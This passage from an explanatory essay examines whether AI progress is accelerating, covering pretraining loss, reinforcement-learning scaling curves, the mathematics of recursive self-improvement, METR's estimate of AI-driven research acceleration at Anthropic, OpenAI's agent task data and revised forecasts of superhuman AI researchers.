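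The source of OpenAI's progress may have shifted from longer outputs to better base models. In 2024 and 2025, its models learned to use long outputs much better, while their base models barely changed. In 2026, the base models improved quickly. If gains from longer outputs slowed at about the same time, the scores could keep rising at a steady pace.

METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a note that has had less review than its reports. One test would be to make models answer without writing out any reasoning. If the hypothesis is right, their scores should have changed little between GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 and then risen sharply.

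Ivanov's study gives some independent support for the two-part picture. He fitted a formula that predicts a model's score from its release date and its base model's loss. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% range 4.8 to 9.0). The best downloadable models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about half of their progress came without any fall in loss. Ivanov warns that the result may not apply to closed models such as OpenAI's. A limit on loss alone would give companies a stronger reason to improve models by other means.

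### Ceilings in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning has limits of its own. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues studied them in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), using more than 400,000 hours of processing on graphics chips. They trained models on problems with checkable answers and measured the share they solved on a separate set. Within a single training recipe, performance R followed an S-curve in compute C:

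R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting performance, A is the ceiling, M is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain, and B sets the steepness. The curve is logistic in the logarithm of compute, like METR's curve for success against task length.

The curve has to level off eventually, because no model can solve more than 100% of the problems. But the fitted ceilings were well below 100%, and they depended on the training recipe. In one experiment, calculating the model's final layer with more precise arithmetic raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Other choices, such as how to average the training signal, mainly changed how quickly a model approached its ceiling. A recipe that did better in a small run could therefore do worse in a large one because its ceiling was lower.

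Khatri and colleagues also fitted the curve to the first half of a run of 100,000 chip-hours, and its extension closely matched the second half. This forecast was far more accurate than early forecasts of COVID-19 or oil because the model, the problems and the recipe stayed the same throughout. A curve fitted to one recipe can't predict when someone will find a better one.

Reinforcement learning may also have grown faster for a while because it used so little compute at first. A 2025 comment on the forum post *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* suggests that the recent acceleration in METR's trend came from reinforcement learning catching up with the scale of pretraining. If reinforcement learning goes from 1% of a company's training compute to 50%, its compute grows 50-fold on top of any growth in the total. After that, it can't grow much faster than the total. The comment estimates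 that the catch-up would move time horizons ahead by less than a year. METR's results of November 2026 still showed fast growth, so either the catch-up lasted longer than expected or new recipes and better pretraining sustained the growth after it ended.

The boost did not reach every company at once. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024) that OpenAI's scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suggests that large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning caused both changes. Many people credit AI coding agents for the later one, but agents were still poor when OpenAI sped up by a similar amount. Epoch AI also found that acceleration coincided with reasoning models, but notes that companies began to use more computing power for running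 models over the same few months, so the effects are hard to separate.

These results resemble the overlapping S-curves of chips more than a single S-curve. Each reinforcement-learning recipe has its own limit, and companies replace recipes or turn to another stage of training when the gains become too expensive. But the stages do not simply replace each other. Pretraining was never obsolete, and it became a major source of progress again after OpenAI had largely neglected it, much as gas-discharge lamps regained their lead after almost 20 years. In late 2024 a forecaster could have been right that OpenAI's pretraining had stalled but wrong to conclude that AI progress as a whole had stalled.

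The same caution applies to the fast fall of 2026. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. Starting from 0.76, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about five months at the 2026 rate, but in almost three years at the earlier one. The average rate since GPT-4, about 0.04 a year, gives about 17 months. It includes both the stalled years and the recovery, so it is the best guide of the three if OpenAI was mostly working through a backlog. If the company has found a way to keep improving pretraining at the new pace, that should be visible in its next few base models.

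## AI that speeds up AI research

AI companies now use their models to write code, run experiments and monitor training runs for the next models. If better models speed up this research, and the research then produces better models sooner, AI progress reinforces itself even without more money or chips. Growth could then be hyperbolic, with each doubling taking less time than the one before. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. But AI research gets harder as it advances, so a doubling of speed does not show that progress can keep accelerating.

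### The number that decides the shape

Software efficiency is the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability. The time it takes to train a model to GPT-2's pretraining loss fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). That is about nine and a half doublings of efficiency.

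Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. Another doubling of efficiency then requires total effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last. When people do the research, a company has to hire more of them to keep up. If AI does it, software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips do twice as much research. Each doubling then takes

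2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before.

With r = 2, this factor is 0.71. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next three take 8.5, 6 and 4.2 months, and infinitely many doublings fit into 12 / (1 − 0.71), or about 41 months. With r = 0.7, the factor is 1.35, so the doublings take 12, 16, 22 and 29 months, and progress keeps slowing. With r = 1, growth is exponential.

| r | Second doubling | Software 32 times as efficient | Formula reaches infinity |
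|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 | 7 months | 28 months | 30 months |
| 2 | 8.5 months | 34 months | 41 months |
| 1.2 | 11 months | 4 years | 9 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 5 years | never |
| 0.7 | 16 months | 10 years | never |
| 0.4 | 34 months | 98 years | never |

As with the 1960 population forecast, the formula reaches infinity on a particular date, so something outside it has to change before then. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine better than people at designing machines would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion. But in the lower rows, where r is below 1, there is no explosion, even though AI already does all the research in this example.

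### Estimates of r

Estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. A 2025 model by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden used a central value of 1.2 and a range of 0.4 to 3.6, which covers every row of the table.

The range is wide partly because no one outside the companies knows how much research went into past progress. If total research effort doubled five times while efficiency rose 700-fold, r was about 1.9, but if effort doubled ten times, r was just under 1. Cunningham and colleagues write that the largest unknowns include how fast efficiency grows inside the companies and how the companies divide research spending between people and computing power.

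They also approach the question by estimating how much a more capable model raises the productivity of AI research, with capability measured in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. For the acceleration to sustain itself without growth in staff or computing power, each additional point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Based on engineers' reports of their own productivity, they estimate that the actual figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, productivity would grow by a factor of 2.4 at 9% per point, compared with a factor of 4 at 15%.

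By this estimate, the loop was slightly too weak for self-sustaining acceleration, but Cunningham and colleagues saw signs that it was getting stronger. They call the calculation rough and do not rule out such acceleration in the near future.

### Bottlenecks

The calculation with r assumes that AI can do every part of the research. Suppose instead that a project takes 100 days of work, and that AI can do 90 days of that work but people still have to do the other 10.

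| Speed of AI on its share | Project takes | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|
| Same as people | 100 days | none |
| 10 times as fast | 19 days | 5.3-fold |
| 100 times as fast | 10.9 days | 9.2-fold |
| Infinitely fast | 10 days | 10-fold |

If people still have to do a tenth of the research work, automating the rest can speed it up at most tenfold. This is Amdahl's law, with the work people do in place of the part of a program that cannot run in parallel. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), a report on the company's own researchers, predicts that the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up a growing share of their time and become the main bottlenecks.

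The cap can rise. If AI learns to do half of the remaining tenth, the cap doubles to 20-fold. A company can also raise it by reorganising the work, for example by letting AI try ten ideas instead of asking an expert to choose the best one. But this replaces human judgment with experiments, which need computing power.

The need to run experiments limits the speed of research even when AI does all the thinking. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) uses a simple model in which labour and computing power for experiments matter equally. In this model, ten times as much labour with the same computing power makes research about 3.2 times as fast (the square root of ten). If researchers can't substitute labour for experiments this easily, the gain is smaller. Computing power is still growing quickly, but electricity, chips and money limit how long that can last.

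Research also involves a delay, because an improvement helps the next round of research only after the company has trained, tested and adopted a model that contains it. Burtsev (2026) studies this delay in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* using a reproduction number R, much like the one used for epidemics. R is the extra research productivity that a small improvement brings, divided by how much harder the improvement makes further progress. Improvements build on each other from one model to the next if R is above 1, and their effect fades if it is below 1.

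If the delay is τ, the effect of an improvement cannot grow at a rate faster than (ln R)/τ, however much labour and computing power the company adds. With R = 1.5 and a delay of six months, the effect doubles about every ten months at best. Shortening the delay to three months would cut the doubling time to about five months.

A period of acceleration can also end because research gets harder. In Burtsev's example, a given approach to AI has an upper limit, and research is four times as hard halfway to that limit as at the start. Suppose that AI's help stays equally strong and arrives without delay. If R starts at 1.5, progress is fastest a third of the way to the limit, at only 1.2 times its initial speed. If R starts at 3, progress is fastest two-thirds of the way there, at six times its initial speed. In both cases the result is an S-curve with its inflection point where R falls to 1.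 A new approach could raise the limit and start another S-curve.

Companies also learn from each other. If each improvement at one of two companies leads to 0.6 further improvements there and 0.5 at the other, neither company has a self-amplifying loop alone, but together they do, because their combined gain is 1.1, which is above 1.

### METR's investigation at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The team interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

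METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said that a factor near 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising. The estimate is based on AECI, Anthropic's capability index.

| Analysis | Speed compared with the earlier trend |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
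| Range across other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including other companies' models | 1.4 times |

METR suggests that the figure in the last row may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

The curve can also be interpreted as a single jump in scores, which might have been caused by Mythos, a more capable line of models that Anthropic introduced in 2026. The forum user dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart with a jump at Mythos and found that progress afterwards was still 1.63 times as fast as before. dprkay guesses that progress was about 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026 and reached twice the old speed only recently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that a single jump is plausible from the public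 models alone, but that the scores of unreleased models rule it out.

The cause of the acceleration is harder to establish than its size. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and says that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. Other possible causes include hiring, which two of the 11 researchers quoted in METR's report mentioned as a major factor, and a backlog of earlier research, like the one that probably contributed to OpenAI's jump in pretraining.

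METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, so outsiders can't check METR's reasons. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, still considers the central finding significant, and notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

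### How much faster are the researchers?

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, points out that doubling the overall pace requires a much larger gain in research labour. Part of AI progress comes from growing training compute, which AI agents did not speed up, so better algorithms have to supply the whole increase. If algorithms normally improve sixfold a year and training compute grows fivefold, algorithms would have to improve about 2.9 times as fast to double the combined rate.

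To allow for uncertainty about AI's contribution, Cotra uses a factor of 2 to 3. If labour and experiments are equally important, research labour would have to become 4 to 9 times as productive. Ideas also become harder to find at a faster rate when research speeds up, so Cotra raises the figure to perhaps tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold.

A tenfold gain in this sense means that researchers do everything ten times as fast, including thinking and meetings, which is much more than writing ten times as much code. Engineers at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa (2026) argued in METR's *Notes* in July that, under standard economic assumptions, eight times as much code implies that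 individual researchers are more than twice as productive.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* judged in April that a fourfold speed-up of everything employees do was very unlikely. If Cotra's calculation is right, the speed-up was more than twice that by autumn. But her calculation starts from METR's estimate, so it cannot confirm that estimate, and people may misjudge how much faster they work. If progress is only 1.4 times as fast as before, the same calculation gives a much smaller gain.

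Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is crossed when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra thinks the company has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold, but agreed that catastrophic risks from those models were low.

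### OpenAI's research tasks

OpenAI's evidence is more about the research work than the resulting models. In mid-August its research staff used 3.1 agent-workdays for every day of human work, counting eight hours of an agent's running time as a workday. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices. Researchers ran more experiments than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, but they also had more computing power.

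OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November, gives newer figures. In October, agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks people gave them, up from 23% in March. The median researcher's daily use had risen to $2,400.

Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference. In the six months before the September report, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what agents wrote.

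If agents finished 46% of all research work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go 1.85 times as fast. At 23%, it would go 1.3 times as fast. These figures are only illustrations, since agents also help with tasks they can't finish alone, and checking their work takes time. Researchers also choose what to delegate, so the tasks are not a random sample of research. The success rate rises if researchers learn to avoid what agents do badly and falls if they give agents harder tasks as agents improve.

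In September OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether tasks succeeded and left out those with an uncertain outcome. It also warned that research as a whole would probably speed up less than these measures indicate.

### Superhuman researchers in 2027?

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, changed its forecasts within days of METR's report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) define the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the forecaster in the group who expected the fastest progress, gave a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. All the forecasters now think it will probably happen in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. The group urges companies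 to do so.

They take METR's estimate to mean that AI alone has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. This matches the arithmetic, since 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9 is about 0.7, which brings the total to 1.7. They then use several methods to estimate a date.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | mid-2028 |
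| Extend Anthropic's figures on automated tasks | late 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gain per point of capability | July or December 2027 |
| Their full model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

Most of the dates depend on Anthropic's figures or METR's reading of them, so they aren't independent confirmations of one forecast. The full model also failed a test that autumn. Even its most aggressive version had given less than a 4% chance that AI would make progress 1.7 times as fast by November 2026. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that they don't yet know why it was wrong. When they also required runs to match a speed-up of 1.2 times in May, the model gave a later date.

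Other forecasts had also predicted slower progress. In February, Kwa used a simplified, eight-parameter version of the same model and predicted that AI would automate 99% of AI research in about 2032. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. The forecasters were right to revise their views when progress was faster than expected, but such large revisions show how much the predicted dates depend on a few recent data points.

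### Naam's and Narayanan's objections

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) accepts that AI already helps to improve AI, but doubts that this feedback loop can run away. He estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. He argues that returns diminish sharply, that keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources, and that better AI may be needed just to prevent a slowdown. His chart of the loop's strength cites the model by Cunningham and colleagues, who estimate that the required strength is only about 1.7 times the current level. Naam interprets the evidence from inside the companies, including OpenAI's September data, much more pessimistically.

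One of Naam's arguments in his 27 September essay was that there was no sign of runaway acceleration. METR's report weakens that argument, but a doubling of speed is still compatible with his main claim. Even with r below 1, handing work to AI speeds up progress for a while. The speedup then fades as ideas become harder to find, unless AI's contribution keeps growing. Burtsev makes the related point that progress can be rapid with R below 1, and that R can be above 1 before any acceleration is visible. Evidence for a self-sustaining loop would have to show that progress keeps getting faster over several generations of models without faster growth in computing power or staff.

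The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan distinguishes automating tasks from speeding up progress. In *Could AI slow science?* (2025), he and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that scientists publish far more papers than they used to, but science has not advanced correspondingly faster. By the same reasoning, agents that complete half of the tasks at OpenAI may produce more code and experiments without speeding up discovery much, if the limit is knowing which questions are worth asking.

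This is a strong objection to treating lines of code or completed tasks as measures of progress. It applies less to METR's estimate, which measures how good the finished models are, though mainly on tasks with clear answers. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish such narrow abilities from the broad ones that matter to the economy, and show that narrow abilities could accelerate without broad ones. AI might then become much better at improving the software that trains it while its effect on other work grew more slowly.

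### The distance to the limit

None of these positions requires software to improve forever. Training a useful model always takes some computation, so efficiency must have a ceiling, even if no one knows where it is. The disagreement is about how far above present ability the ceiling lies and how quickly AI will approach it. Naam expects progress that is very rapid by the standards of nearly any other technology. Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay and is undecided about the explosion, thinks AI in 2040 will look godlike either way.

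How much the ceiling's height matters depends on r. The table assumes that the first doubling takes 12 months, that research effort rises in step with software, and that r stays constant until software reaches the ceiling.

| r | Ceiling 1,000 times today's efficiency | Ceiling a million times today's efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.3 years | 3.4 years |
| 1.2 | 6.3 years | 8.3 years |
| 0.7 | 53 years | 1,100 years |

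With r = 2, software reaches either ceiling at almost the same time, so the height of the ceiling determines how capable AI becomes but hardly affects when it gets there. With r = 0.7, progress becomes slow long before either ceiling, so someone alive today would see little difference between the two ceilings. Progress near the ceiling would probably be slower than the table shows in every row, because r is likely to fall as the remaining improvements run out.
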